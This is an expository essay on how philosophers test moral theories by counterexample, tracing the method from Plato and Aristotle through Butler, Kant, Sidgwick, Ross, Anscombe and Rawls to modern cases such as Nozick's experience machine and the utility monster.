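# Testing moral theories by counterexample

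## What counts as a counterexample to a moral theory

A moral theory is a general account of what makes acts right or outcomes good, and it should hold for every case in its scope. In the classic form of utilitarianism, probably the best-known moral theory, the right act is whichever one produces the most happiness overall. A theory can also be much narrower, such as "Always keep your promises." Philosophers often test moral theories by counterexample. They look for a real or imagined situation in which the theory recommends something that seems plainly wrong, then ask whether to give up the theory or change their minds about the situation.

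The test compares a theory's verdict on a case with a case judgement. The verdict is what the theory and the facts of the case together imply about the case. The case judgement is a person's own moral assessment of the case, not derived from the theory. Many authors call it an intuition, which suggests a passing reaction, but the judgements that matter for the test are considered ones, which people still hold with confidence after calm and informed reflection. If the verdict conflicts with a considered judgement, the case is an apparent counterexample, and it is a real one only if the judgement should be accepted.

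A counterexample can move even someone who already accepts the theory, although she could simply accept the theory's verdict on the case as well. *The Method of Counterexamples*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Colorado, sensibly attributes this to the way people adopt general moral claims, usually with only a few kinds of case in mind. A case they never considered can show that the claim conflicts with what they cared about before they accepted it.

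Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you come upon a car crash. The driver is badly hurt and nobody else is near. You will miss the lunch if you stop, but the driver will probably die if you don't. The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) gives a brief version of this case in *The Right and the Good*, with an appointment "for some trivial purpose" and an accident whose victims need relief. Teachers of ethics still use it. In 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023), the accident victim is your mother, which makes the test a little less clear because a parent has claims on you that a stranger lacks.

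### The argument and its reverse

Against the rule "always keep your promises", the argument runs as follows.

1. If the rule is true, you ought to drive on to lunch.
2. It is false that you ought to drive on to lunch.
3. Therefore the rule is false.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is that the verdict follows from the theory, and premise 2 rests on the case judgement. Brun (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, separates the stages of such an argument in a similar way: someone presents a scenario and a question, someone thinks it through and reaches a result, and someone then draws a conclusion about a theory, usually relying on unstated assumptions. A strong reaction to the scenario belongs to the middle stage and can't refute a theory without the rest of the argument.

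A defender of the rule can start from the same conflict and go the other way.

1. If the rule is true, you ought to drive on to lunch.
2. The rule is true.
3. Therefore you ought to drive on to lunch, and the judgement that you should stop is mistaken.

This argument is valid too. Someone who makes it keeps the theory and accepts its unwelcome verdict, which philosophers call biting the bullet. Logic alone establishes only that the rule, the claim that it yields this verdict, and the judgement against the verdict cannot all be true. As Brun puts it, a thought experiment can show that a revision is needed but cannot by itself settle what to revise. That depends on which of the conflicting claims is better supported, and many philosophers decide this by seeking reflective equilibrium, in which they adjust both principles and considered judgements until the two fit each other. The crash is an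 easy case because hardly anyone is surer that promises bind without exception than that one should stop for a dying driver.

### Universal claims and pro tanto claims

A single case is enough to refute this rule because the rule applies to every promise. If there is one promise that you ought to break, the rule is false, however many others you ought to keep.

But the crash doesn't refute the weaker claim that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, though other considerations may count for more. A claim that a feature counts for or against an act but can be outweighed is called pro tanto. Ross used the phrase "prima facie duty" for the same idea, and apologised for it because it wrongly suggests a duty that only seems to exist at first sight. He compared such a duty to a force in physics. Gravity pulls a body in one direction, but the body's path depends on all the forces acting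 on it, so a rising balloon is not evidence against gravity. He also observed that after you break a promise for a good reason, you feel some compunction and recognise that you should make it up to your friend somehow. Both would be hard to explain if the crash had cancelled the promise.

To refute a pro tanto claim, the University of Colorado notes recommend a case in which most people would not think the act wrong overall and no weighty reason in its favour could explain why. Their example against "divorce is always prima facie wrong" is a couple without children who have both found that they prefer living alone. If nothing is wrong with that divorce, and no great good excuses it, then being a divorce does not in itself make an act wrong. Cases in which keeping a rule leads to disaster, which the notes call "doomsday-style" counterexamples, work only against absolute rules. A defender of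 a pro tanto claim can agree that you should avert the disaster and still hold that you had some reason to keep the rule.

A counterexample to the claim that every promise counts might be a promise to have lunch with a friend who got you to agree by lying to you. You stay at home with a novel instead. If that seems perfectly all right, it is evidence against the claim, because the pleasure of reading a novel can hardly outweigh a promise that counts. People will disagree about this case more than about the crash, because claims that allow for outweighing are typically harder to attack with an uncontroversial example.

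### Why an imagined case can count

A counterexample to a moral theory can be imaginary, like the crash on the way to lunch. By contrast, only a real swan of another colour can refute a factual generalisation such as "all swans are white". The difference, according to the University of Colorado notes, is that many moral generalisations cover possible acts as well as actual ones. Someone who says that breaking a promise is always wrong is making a claim about what promise-breaking is like, and means it to apply to promises that nobody has made yet.

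The philosopher Michael Huemer defended the use of such cases in an essay against Objectivism, the school of Ayn Rand, whose followers tend to reject hypothetical examples in ethics. Bet On It's *Huemer's "The Use of Hypothetical Examples"* reprints the passage. The objection is that nothing about the real world can follow from premises about an unreal one. Huemer replies with a valid form of inference that has one conditional nested inside another:

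- A → (B → C)
- B → not-C
- Therefore, not-A

Let A be "you ought always to keep your promises", B "you come upon the crash on your way to lunch", and C "you ought to drive on". Both premises are hypothetical, but the conclusion is not. Someone who gives this argument never asserts B, just as someone who says "If you lose your mittens, you will get no pie" does not assert that you will lose them.

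Huemer adds that the arrow stands for the ordinary "if it were so, it would be so", not the material conditional of introductory logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. The argument depends on this distinction. On the material reading, if there is no crash, then "if there is a crash, you ought to drive on" and "if there is a crash, you ought not to" are both true, and nothing follows about promises. On the ordinary reading, the two statements exclude each other, provided that such a crash is possible. That proviso is easy to leave out. Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, examined two of Roy Sorensen's well-known logical schemas for refutation by thought experiment and found that the propositions in them are inconsistent only if one adds a further premise. This doesn't undermine the practice, but it is a reason to be somewhat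 cautious about the claim that "the logic is trivial".

A defender of a moral theory might try to escape a counterexample by inferring that the case never occurs. In *Ought to Is*, Basl and Coons (2017) describe a student who is equally convinced that maximising utility is never wrong and that killing an innocent child is always wrong. He concludes that killing an innocent child never maximises utility. The inference is valid but seems absurd. One could just as well reason that, because promises always bind and one must always stop for the dying, nobody who has promised to meet a friend for lunch ever comes upon a crash on the way. Basl and Coons trace the fault to the way people hold moral principles. If the student takes both of his principles to be true whatever the facts turn out to be, they imply that a conflict between them is impossible. But he knows that whether the conflict arises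 is a contingent matter, so he has to give up at least one principle.

Someone inventing a case may change the facts but must not assume that different moral principles hold in the imagined situation. The German paper *Sind Gedankenexperimente in der praktischen Philosophie besonders?* (roughly, "Are thought experiments in practical philosophy special?") identifies this as the only restriction peculiar to thought experiments about value. The restriction also lets the result carry over to the actual world.

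Huemer defends using invented cases even when real ones are available by comparing them to experimental controls. He borrows an example from David Hume. Suppose that everyone's paper money doubled overnight and nothing else changed. Nobody would be richer, because the country would have the same capital and labour. No real episode changes only the money supply. Moral factors also occur together in real life, but an invented pair of cases can differ in just one of them. Philosophers disagree about how far to trust judgements about very strange cases, but the crash is not such a case.

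### Auxiliary assumptions

A defender who finds the verdict intolerable can still deny that it follows from the theory. A theory seldom yields a verdict from the description of a case alone. It also needs auxiliary assumptions, which are premises from outside the theory. In the promise example, one of these is that you promised to come *whatever happened*. The defender may say that a lunch promise carries an understood condition, "unless something serious comes up". Then stopping at the crash breaks no promise, and the case doesn't count against the rule.

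The critic can respond by changing the case so that your friend, who has been let down before, made you promise "no matter what". The defender might insist that even this promise doesn't cover real emergencies. But each such reply makes the rule less informative. If every exception people would accept counts as an unstated part of the promise, the rule can no longer conflict with anyone's judgement, and it gives no guidance beyond that judgement.

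Ross gave a numerical example of this kind against the view that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would give A 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would give 1,001 units to B, to whom you have promised nothing. All other effects are equal. The view implies that you should break the promise for one extra unit of good, and Ross thought that almost nobody would agree.

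Utilitarians dispute the assumption that "all other effects are equal". Keeping a promise strengthens people's confidence that promises will be kept, and breaking one weakens it. If these effects are worth *x* and *y* respectively, the totals are 1,000 + *x* for keeping the promise and 1,001 − *y* for breaking it, so keeping it has the higher total whenever *x* + *y* is greater than 1. In that case utilitarianism implies the same conclusion that Ross reaches, and the example is not a counterexample.

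Ross responded by raising the figure. Let B's immediate gain be 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, where *z* is as small as you like. After subtracting the damage *y*, breaking the promise yields 1,000 + *x* + *z*, which is *z* more than the 1,000 + *x* from keeping it. Utilitarianism therefore still favors breaking the promise, even with the effects on confidence fully counted, and the question is again whether any surplus, however slight, frees you from your word. Ross then removed those effects altogether. Two men are dying together, alone, and one can still keep a promise he made to the other. Nobody will ever know whether he does. Does the promise no longer bind him? The first move is stronger, and I would say decisive against this particular reply, because it works for any *x* and *y* the utilitarian names. She can still accept the conclusion that the promise should be broken.

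### Acts, outcomes and policies

Whether a case is a counterexample depends on the kind of theory it is used against. "Always keep your promises" is a theory of right action. A theory of good outcomes ranks states of affairs, and on its own it implies nothing about which act is right. Hedonistic utilitarianism combines the two kinds of theory. Ross separated it into the claim that the right act is the one that produces the most good and the claim that only pleasure is good in itself. His cases about promises test the first claim. The University of Colorado notes test the second with a case of someone who enjoys any suffering he happens to see. If his enjoyment does not make the world better, pleasure is not always good in itself. Either case, if it succeeds, refutes hedonistic utilitarianism, which needs both claims. But the onlooker's pleasure does not count against the theory of Ross's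 contemporary G. E. Moore, who thought we should produce the most good but did not think pleasure was the only good.

A value-maximising policy always chooses the option that scores highest on a stated measure of value. In *Are Grotesque Hypotheticals Cheap Shots?*, the economist Bryan Caplan recounts attacking one such policy in a debate with Robin Hanson, who favours economic efficiency, measured by what people would pay, as a guide to policy. Caplan imagined six trillion Nazis, each willing to pay $1 for the Holocaust to happen, and six million Jews, each willing to pay $100,000 to prevent it. The Nazis would pay $6 trillion in total and the Jews $600 billion, so the policy favours genocide, with a surplus of $5.4 trillion. Hanson accepted this conclusion but objected that such examples have little relevance to actual policy analysis.

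Caplan concluded that Hanson's theory is false. That follows if efficiency is supposed to be what makes policies right. But by Caplan's own account, Hanson described himself as merely an adviser helping people to get what they want, and a working rule of that sort is not true or false in the same way. The counterexample is a reason not to adopt the rule without limits. The strength of that reason depends partly on whether a similar case could arise where people would apply the rule, which does not matter when testing a claim about what rightness is.

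### Contradictions and missing verdicts

A moral theory can contradict itself as well as give false verdicts. Suppose you have promised two friends to have lunch with them at the same hour in different towns. "Always keep your promises" implies that you ought to be in both places. Assuming that nobody ought to do what is impossible, the rule contradicts itself. This objection doesn't rely on a judgement about the case, and a defender can't answer it by accepting the verdict, since nobody can comply with it. Pro tanto duties avoid the contradiction because two of them can conflict without both being what you ought to do in the end. Tohăneanu, in *Could Ross’s Pluralist Deontology Solve the Conflicting Duties Problem?*, argues that Ross's theory can resolve such conflicts without falling back on the principle of producing the most good.

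The drawback of Ross's theory is that it often gives no verdict. Ross listed duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others, and held that no general rule determines which of them prevails in a particular case. Michigan Tech's *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, a lecture outline, records the standard complaint that this leaves us without a principle for finding our actual obligations. Ross answered that his rivals are no better off when they have to weigh knowledge against pleasure, and that there is no reason to expect every duty to rest on the same ground.

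A theory that gives no verdict on a case is not wrong about that case. It is incomplete, which is a serious fault only if the theory was supposed to decide every case. But a theory can't be tested against cases it doesn't decide. Ross's list of duties fits the judgement that you should stop at the crash, but it would have fitted the opposite judgement about as well, so the example supports his list less than it may seem to.

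### What a conflict is evidence of

For a moral realist, who thinks that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks or feels, a judgement about a crash can count against a theory because it is evidence about those facts. Ross called the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "the data of ethics" and compared them to sense-perceptions in science. Some are illusory, and we find out which by checking them against other convictions that stand up better to reflection, much as we correct a first look at something by looking more closely.

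Some critics question the comparison between moral judgements and scientific observations. Lecture notes from Pomona College set out an argument by Gilbert Harman. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and judges that a proton made it, the explanation of what she sees includes a real proton. When someone sees hoodlums burning a cat and judges that it is wrong, his upbringing and psychology seem enough to explain the judgement, whether or not there is a moral fact that it is wrong. The notes mention the reply that psychology might explain the physicist's observation too, given how many false theories experiments have seemed to confirm. Klampfer (2018) raises the same worry in *Moral Thought-Experiments, Intuitions, and Heuristics*, using opinion polls. If a pollster asks whether torturing suspected terrorists can be justified, we treat the answers as evidence of what people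 think. If a philosopher asks for a judgement on a scenario with the same content, we are supposed to treat the answers as evidence about torture, and the realist needs to explain the difference.

If morality depends on our attitudes, that particular explanation is no longer needed. *Thought Experiments and the (Ir-)relevance of Intuitions in Philosophy* (Cohnitz, 2020) describes two ways a case can still be a counterexample. In the first, there are no independent facts to discover, and people are working out which principles and judgements to keep. In the second, the facts are partly made up of our own concepts and dispositions to judge, so a judgement helps to show what those are. Either way, the crash shows that "always keep your promises" does not fit what you care about.

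On this view, the conflict can be harder to dismiss than it is for a realist, who must always allow that the judgement is an illusion. No outside fact could show a settled value to be wrong, though you may still have misunderstood the case, or care more about something else that conflicts with that value. But the counterexample also applies to fewer people. Someone who really cared more about keeping his word than about the driver's life would face no counterexample, while a realist could still tell him that he was mistaken.

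## How the method developed, from Plato to Rawls

One of the best-known early counterexamples in ethics appears in the first book of Plato's *Republic*. Socrates is talking with Cephalus, a rich old merchant who thinks the best thing about money is that it saves a decent person from cheating anyone or dying in debt. Socrates draws from this the view that justice is telling the truth and giving back what you have received, then asks whether doing these things is always just. Suppose a friend lends you weapons while he is in his right mind, goes mad, and demands them back. Socrates says anyone would admit that you should not return them, and that you should not be strictly truthful with a man in that state. Cephalus agrees and hands the argument over to his son Polemarchus.

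Socrates took the case that best suited the definition and changed one fact in it. The Greeks had few banks, and Paul Shorey says in the notes to his translation that returning a deposit was the typical example of just conduct throughout antiquity.

The refutation rests on unstated assumptions. McAleer, in *Fathers and Sons*, a commentary on this part of the dialogue, identifies two of them, that a definition of justice must hold without exception and that all just things share a single feature. Cephalus might have rejected the first and said that repaying what you owe is usually just. The argument also assumes that you still owe the weapons to a man who has lost his mind. As McAleer observes, Socrates tests whether a person's beliefs are consistent, and for that purpose Cephalus's sincere agreement is enough. The argument therefore does not assume that there are moral facts independent of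 our opinions.

Polemarchus denies that the weapons are owed to the madman. He cites the poet Simonides, who said that justice is giving each person his due, and explains that friends owe each other good and not harm. He adds that we owe harm to enemies. Socrates answers with another awkward case. People misjudge one another, so a man may take good people for his enemies, and the rule would then have him injure people who have done no wrong. Polemarchus protests that the reasoning can't be right and amends the rule so that a friend is someone who both seems good and is good. Socrates then argues from general premises instead of a third case. He says that harming a man makes him less just and that a just man cannot make others unjust by means of his justice, and he concludes that it is never just to harm anyone. Helping friends and harming enemies was ordinary Greek morality, so Socrates is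 using an argument to overturn a common conviction, a few pages after relying on one to reject a definition.

### Aristotle's reputable opinions

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, written about 335 BC, Aristotle demanded less of a moral theory than Socrates had, and consulted more people. He noted that wealth is good yet has ruined some men, and that courage has ruined others. He held that claims about such matters are true only for the most part, and that an educated person does not expect mathematical precision from them. To refute such a claim, a critic would have to show that it fails in most cases, so the example of the mad friend does not refute the claim that debts should, for the most part, be repaid.

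Aristotle thought it worth consulting the *endoxa*, or reputable opinions, which he described in *Topica*, a treatise on argument, as those accepted by everyone, by most people, or by the most illustrious philosophers. His procedure was to set out how things appear, go through the difficulties, and then try to establish the truth of all the reputable opinions or, failing that, of most of them and the most authoritative. He applied it to weakness of will, or acting against one's own better judgement. Socrates had denied that this ever happens, because he thought people do wrong only through ignorance. Aristotle objected that the denial "plainly contradicts the observed facts". Still, he concluded that Socrates was partly right, because the weak-willed man knows what he should do only in the way that a drunk or sleeping man knows things.

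Frede (2012), in *The Endoxon Mystique*, counts seven reputable opinions in Aristotle's list on self-control and weakness of will, and finds that only two survive intact. One is that the self-controlled person sticks to his reasoning while the weak-willed person abandons it. The other is that the weak-willed person knows his acts are bad but does them anyway because of his feelings. The rest conflict with one another or need correction. Frede also argues, against many modern admirers of the procedure, that Aristotle hardly ever used it elsewhere.

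Aristotle used a counterexample against the view that happiness is virtue. A man might possess virtue and sleep his whole life away, or suffer the greatest misfortunes, and nobody would call him happy, Aristotle wrote, "unless he were maintaining a thesis at all costs". This is a counterexample in the modern manner, and it dismisses anyone who would call the man happy to save the theory. But Aristotle did not think everybody's reaction counted. He held that ethics has to start from what we already recognise as noble or just, and that only people with a good upbringing have such starting points. He thought the young made poor students of the subject because they lack experience and follow their passions.

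### Butler's evenly balanced cases

Some eighteenth-century moralists hoped to reduce all virtue to one principle, which made their theories easier to test. Francis Hutcheson argued in 1725 that virtue consists in benevolence. Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, probably had him in mind in 1736 when he warned careless readers against this idea and gave three cases in a short dissertation, *Of the Nature of Virtue*.

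In the first case, two men compete for something that would benefit them equally. A stranger would have no business taking sides, but it would be virtuous to help the one who is your friend or benefactor. In the second, a man uses fraud or force to take what another has worked for and gives it to a third person, whose pleasure in it will make up for the owner's distress and lost enjoyment. The act is surely vicious, even though no other harm follows. In the third, a man commits an injustice that brings him as much advantage as it costs everyone else. If injustice were wrong only because it leaves a balance of misery, he would have done nothing worse than prefer his own satisfaction to someone else's equal satisfaction.

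Butler made the gains and losses equal in all of these cases, so benevolence gives no reason to choose either way. He therefore needed to claim only that something besides the amount of happiness makes a difference, which is hard to deny, and not that gratitude or justice outweighs a larger amount of happiness. He mentioned that in some imaginable cases murder, perjury and persecution might seem likely to cause no more misery than happiness, but he declined to pursue the thought.

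The judgements Butler relied on came from what he called a moral faculty, by which we approve and disapprove of actions. He observed that we exercise it even on fictional characters, so he had no difficulty with invented cases. He also thought that people in all ages and countries have professed the same general standard of justice, truthfulness and regard for the common good. But his conclusion was narrower than his cases might suggest, because he allowed that God might care only about happiness, and might have given us a conscience that condemns fraud regardless of its results because people with such a conscience are happier on the whole. Benevolence would then be the whole of God's moral character but not the whole of human virtue. A utilitarian can therefore agree with Butler about every case and still hold that happiness is what justifies our having such reactions.

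### Godwin and Kant keep the theory

William Godwin, an English political philosopher, took the opposite view about benefactors. In *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793) he imagined a fire in the palace of Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, in which only Fénelon or a chambermaid could be rescued. Godwin would rescue Fénelon, whose book *Telemachus* would make thousands of readers wiser and happier, and he thought the chambermaid herself ought to prefer this. He would make the same choice if the chambermaid were his own wife, mother or benefactor, and he asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my". He argued that gratitude, understood as preferring someone because she has helped you, is no part of justice or virtue. In later editions he replaced the chambermaid with a valet, and the wife and mother with a brother and father, but kept the same conclusion.

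Many readers would take the second version of the fire as a counterexample to Godwin's theory, but he offered it as an illustration. He explained the contrary judgement by saying that we put our relatives first because we are partial, whereas justice requires us to be impartial. But this explanation would let him dismiss any judgement in favour of particular people, including Butler's, without examining it, and it relies on the principle that the case calls into question. Godwin partly retreated in the preface to his novel *St. Leon* (1799), where he wrote that private affections are inseparable from human nature and need not conflict with an active sense of justice.

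Immanuel Kant was just as firm about a principle that had nothing to do with maximising happiness. In 1797 the Swiss-French writer Benjamin Constant complained that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. As proof he cited a German philosopher who held that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether your friend, whom he is pursuing, is hiding in your house. Constant wanted to restrict the duty rather than abandon it. He argued that you owe the truth only to someone who has a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

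Kant replied in the same year with *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*. He admitted having said something of the kind, although he could not remember where, and defended it. He argued that someone who cannot avoid answering the murderer must answer truthfully. A lie may do the murderer no wrong, he wrote, but it wrongs humanity in general because it helps to destroy the trust in people's statements that contracts depend on.

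He then added to the story. You tell the murderer that your friend is not at home, but the friend has slipped out without your knowledge, and the murderer meets him in the street and kills him. Kant held that you are then answerable for the death. Had you told the truth, neighbours might have seized the murderer while he was searching the house, and whatever happened would not have been your fault. The truthful answer is far more likely to get the friend killed, but Kant was making a point about responsibility. His doctrine, which is hard to accept, is that a liar must answer for the results of his lie, even those he could not foresee, while someone who does his duty need not answer for what follows.

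Lee (2009), in *Intuition, Morality and Principles*, tells the story with a Nazi at the door and remarks that it works as a refutation only if moral theories must be judged by our intuitions. Kant denied that examples had this authority. In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he had written that one could give morality no worse advice than to derive it from examples, since we must first judge every example by principles. He also thought his own principles forbade the lie, but this is less clear than he supposed. Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Right to Lie* (1986) that one of them, the requirement to act only on a maxim that everyone could follow, permits it. The murderer expects you not to know what he intends, so the lie would still deceive him even if everyone in your position told it.

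### Sidgwick's examination of common sense

Constant had repaired a rule by adding a condition. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick asked how many such conditions the ordinary moral rules need, and whether anything definite remains once we have added them. He was looking for principles that we can see to be true without proof, and he came to require four things of them: their terms must be clear and precise, they must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, they must be consistent with one another, and people competent to judge must generally agree on them.

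The rule that we should keep our promises seems self-evident at first, so Sidgwick tested it against difficult cases. He asked whether a promise binds you if the other person got it by force or fraud, if keeping it would now hurt him or harm you far more than it benefits him, or if he has died and can no longer release you. Sidgwick found that thoughtful people hesitate or disagree over such questions, and that the rule no longer looks self-evident once we restate it to take account of them. He found similar trouble with the rule against lying, since most people would lie to an invalid to spare him a dangerous shock. He also thought that if we may kill in defence of ourselves or others, it is strange that we may not lie for the same purpose, an argument that applies to Constant's example of the murderer.

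Socrates had needed a confident judgement that it would be wrong to return the weapons, but Sidgwick could use cases about which people were unsure, because their hesitation showed that a rule was unclear. He thought common-sense rules a good practical guide for ordinary people in ordinary circumstances, but he would not accept them as axioms. Only a small number of abstract principles passed his test, including the principle that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. He used this principle to support utilitarianism, which he also defended by arguing that it explains both the rules of common sense and many of their exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* cites him for the idea that a moral theory gains support by accounting for a wide range of moral facts.

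The test may favour abstract principles too much, because a principle that mentions no particular kind of act gives people little to hesitate over, whatever its merits. Sidgwick also admitted a conflict in his own results. He found it reasonable to aim at everyone's happiness and also reasonable to aim above all at one's own, and he could not prove that the two aims always coincide. He did not treat common sense as decisive against utilitarian conclusions. He accepted that it might be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, while acknowledging that ordinary morality rejects this.

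### Ross on promises

Ross again treated ordinary convictions as able to refute a theory. He aimed his promise examples of 1930 mainly at Moore, who counted other goods besides pleasure, so a utilitarian could not escape them by doing the same. Ross began by observing that a person who keeps a promise usually thinks of his past act of giving his word, and hardly at all of the total results. He complained that utilitarians treat other people only as possible beneficiaries of what we do, when they may also be our creditors, children, friends, or people to whom we have promised something.

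Ross's theory of pro tanto duties also fits the older cases fairly well. When the murderer is at the door, you have a reason to tell the truth and a much stronger reason to protect your friend, and you need not decide, as Constant did, that the murderer has lost the right to the truth. Sidgwick's questions about promises are less damaging to it as well. Someone who hesitates over a promise that would take great sacrifice to keep may be unsure how much it weighs without doubting that it counts. In Ross's numerical example, a promise with any weight at all is enough to decide the case, as gratitude was between Butler's two competitors.

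Ross thought that general moral principles are as self-evident as the axioms of mathematics, but that we have only probable opinion about our actual duty in a particular case. On his account, we notice that keeping one particular promise is right so far as it goes, then notice the same about another, and eventually grasp the general principle. He quoted Aristotle, whose *Ethics* he had translated, as saying that the decision in a particular case rests with perception.

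Ross held that in ethics we have access to the facts only by thinking about them. He knew that no one would base a natural science on what educated people think before they have studied the subject, but a scientist can check those opinions against observation. He thought that asking people to give up their actual sense of right and wrong for the sake of a theory was like asking them to disown their experience of beauty because it did not meet a theory's conditions. This is a powerful reply to someone like Godwin, provided that moral convictions are as widely shared as Ross believed.

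### Anscombe's refusal

Ross accepted that other considerations could outweigh any duty, including the duty not to punish the innocent. He wrote that the interests of society may sometimes be so deeply involved as to make it right to punish an innocent man. Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher then at Oxford, thought this put him on the same side as the utilitarians he had criticised. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), where she coined the word "consequentialism", she wrote that philosophers like Ross only appeared not to be consequentialists.

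Elizabeth Anscombe would not treat the judicial execution of an innocent person as a test case. If someone really thought, in advance, that it was an open question whether to rule out procuring one, she did not want to argue with him: "he shows a corrupt mind". She allowed that someone who thought so in a real emergency was merely a normally tempted human being. When she read "Modern Moral Philosophy" to an audience, someone raised the case of a government that must execute an innocent man or face war with hydrogen bombs. She answered that people who invent such cases assume that only two courses are open, when nobody can know beforehand that the government could not pretend to comply and arrange for the victim to escape. She also suspected that making hypothetical decisions to do terrible things disposes people to consent to similar acts in far less desperate circumstances.

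So Anscombe thought this judgement didn't have to give way to any theory and didn't need a theory to support it. Her complaint about the two courses is a good one against anybody who uses the story as practical advice, but it is weaker against a philosopher testing a principle, who can stipulate that every escape plan would fail and ask again. Refusing to answer doesn't help him decide which principle to accept, though it is a reminder that anyone who agrees to weigh a conviction has already conceded that something might outweigh it.

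### Rawls's body of data

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls hoped to find a procedure by which reasonable people could decide whether a moral principle is sound. He compared the task to inductive logic, which tries to state the standards of good scientific reasoning. One way to find those standards is to study the inferences that competent investigators accept. Rawls thought ethics could likewise find its principles by studying the judgements of competent people about particular conflicts of interest.

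A competent judge, as Rawls described her, has at least average intelligence and knowledge of the world, is willing to hear reasons on both sides, knows her own prejudices, and can enter sympathetically into other people's interests. He took care not to define competence by what she believes about right and wrong. Otherwise the defender of a theory could declare everyone incompetent who disagreed with it. He then laid down which of her judgements count as considered:

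- she has nothing to fear from the consequences of her decision and nothing to gain from it;
- the case involves an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult;
- she has looked into the facts and given each side a fair hearing;
- she feels certain of her judgement;
- there is evidence that other competent judges have decided similar cases in the same way;
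- she has not reached the judgement by consciously applying a moral principle.

The last condition keeps the test from being circular. If a utilitarian judges a case by adding up happiness, her judgement is not evidence for utilitarianism. Ross had already called moral convictions data, but Rawls set out in advance which judgements to collect, so that nobody could choose them to suit a favourite theory.

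A set of principles fits the data if someone who applied it intelligently to the same cases, consulting only the principles, would reach the same judgements. There were further tests. Competent judges should come to accept the principles after open discussion, and the principles should help to settle cases on which such judges had disagreed. Finally, a principle might prevail over some of the considered judgements if the judges compared the two and became convinced that the judgement was mistaken. Judges could therefore revise either the principles or their judgements. Rawls developed this into the method of reflective equilibrium, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, admits considered judgements at every level of generality.

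In 1951 Rawls required that judgements concern an actual conflict of interests, which excluded all judgements about hypothetical cases. This ruled out a great deal of evidence, including the friend who went mad, Butler's thief, the fire at Fénelon's palace and Ross's two dying men. The restriction did not catch on, and from 1967 philosophers were inventing cases more artificial than any of these.

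## How counterexamples are constructed

Most of the invented cases in modern moral philosophy come from a few operations that anyone can repeat on a new theory. You start with what the theory counts as important, change one thing about the situation, work out the theory's verdict, and ask whether you can accept it. *Recipes for Moral Paradox* (Sneddon 2012) gives numbered steps of this sort for building moral paradoxes. In one recipe, you find something that gives people a reason to act, then devise a situation in which it also gives them a reason to do the opposite. Suppose a corporation that violates human rights abroad owns land near you. Occupying the land is a good way to protest, but only because people ought to respect private property. If nobody had a reason to stay off the land, occupying it wouldn't work as a protest.

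*Directed Reflective Equilibrium*, by Spiekermann, Axelsen and colleagues, distinguishes between using cases to model moral considerations, in a setting where we can add or remove complications, and using them to elicit a judgement. A counterexample needs both, and most of the skill is in the modelling.

### Raising what the theory counts

To test a theory on which only one thing matters, philosophers can imagine a situation with as much of that thing as they like and hardly anything else of value. The theory implies that the situation is excellent. If the situation seems to lack something, the theory has probably left something out.

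Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, constructed a counterexample to the view that all that matters in a person's life is how it feels from the inside. He imagined a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and once inside you don't know you are in the machine. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. The view implies that a lifetime in the tank would be at least as good as any other life, but Nozick expected his readers to refuse it. He suggested that we want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make.

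Nozick then repeated the operation. Someone might object that a person in a tank is neither brave nor kind, so he added a transformation machine that first makes you whatever sort of person you would like to be. Someone might also want to make a difference to the world, so he added a result machine that produces whatever results you would have produced. Anyone who still refuses to use the machines must care about something that none of them supplies. Nozick thought it might be living our own lives, which a machine cannot do for us.

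Some readers say they would plug into Nozick's experience machine. Nozick returned to the case in 1989 and asked them whether their first impulse had been to refuse, and whether they had changed their minds only after reasoning that nothing but experience could matter. Rawls would not have counted a judgement reached that way.

A more serious reply is that people are biased in favour of the life they already have (status quo bias). Someone who refuses the machine may be attached to her family and her plans rather than to reality as such. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to suppose that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave it, and many of them preferred to stay. This weakens the original case, but Nozick also had another, involving no machine, that is harder to explain away. A man is proud of his art, his marriage and his children. He never finds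 out that the critics are only pretending to admire his work, his wife has secret lovers, and his children detest him. Few of us would wish such a life for our own children, however pleasant it felt. Status quo bias can't easily account for that judgement, because making it doesn't involve giving up a familiar life.

Nozick used the same operation against utilitarianism. He imagined a creature, the utility monster, that gets far more happiness from any resource than anyone else would lose by giving it up. If a loaf of bread is worth 1 unit of happiness to a hungry person and 100 to the monster, the total is 99 units higher when the monster eats it. If the same is true of every other loaf, utilitarianism implies that we should give the monster all the bread and starve.

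Derek Parfit replied that with billions of people in misery, the monster's life would have to be millions of times better than any we know, and that we cannot imagine such a life even dimly. Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* uses this point to explain why the case seems so damning. People who try to imagine the monster picture a creature somewhat happier than they are, and they correctly judge that feeding everyone to it would be a terrible waste. Giving the monster a longer life wouldn't help much either. It would be foolish to trade fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred and an even chance of instant death, which suggests that the second fifty are worth less than the first.

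Suffering is different because there is no plausible limit to how much one creature could suffer. Chappell therefore imagines a monster that cannot die and is always in agony. Any resource that would spare one of us a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. If the resources do not yet belong to anyone, he thinks it very plausible that the monster should get them all. He admits this is less obvious if we must give up what we already own and die as a result, though he suspects status quo bias here too.

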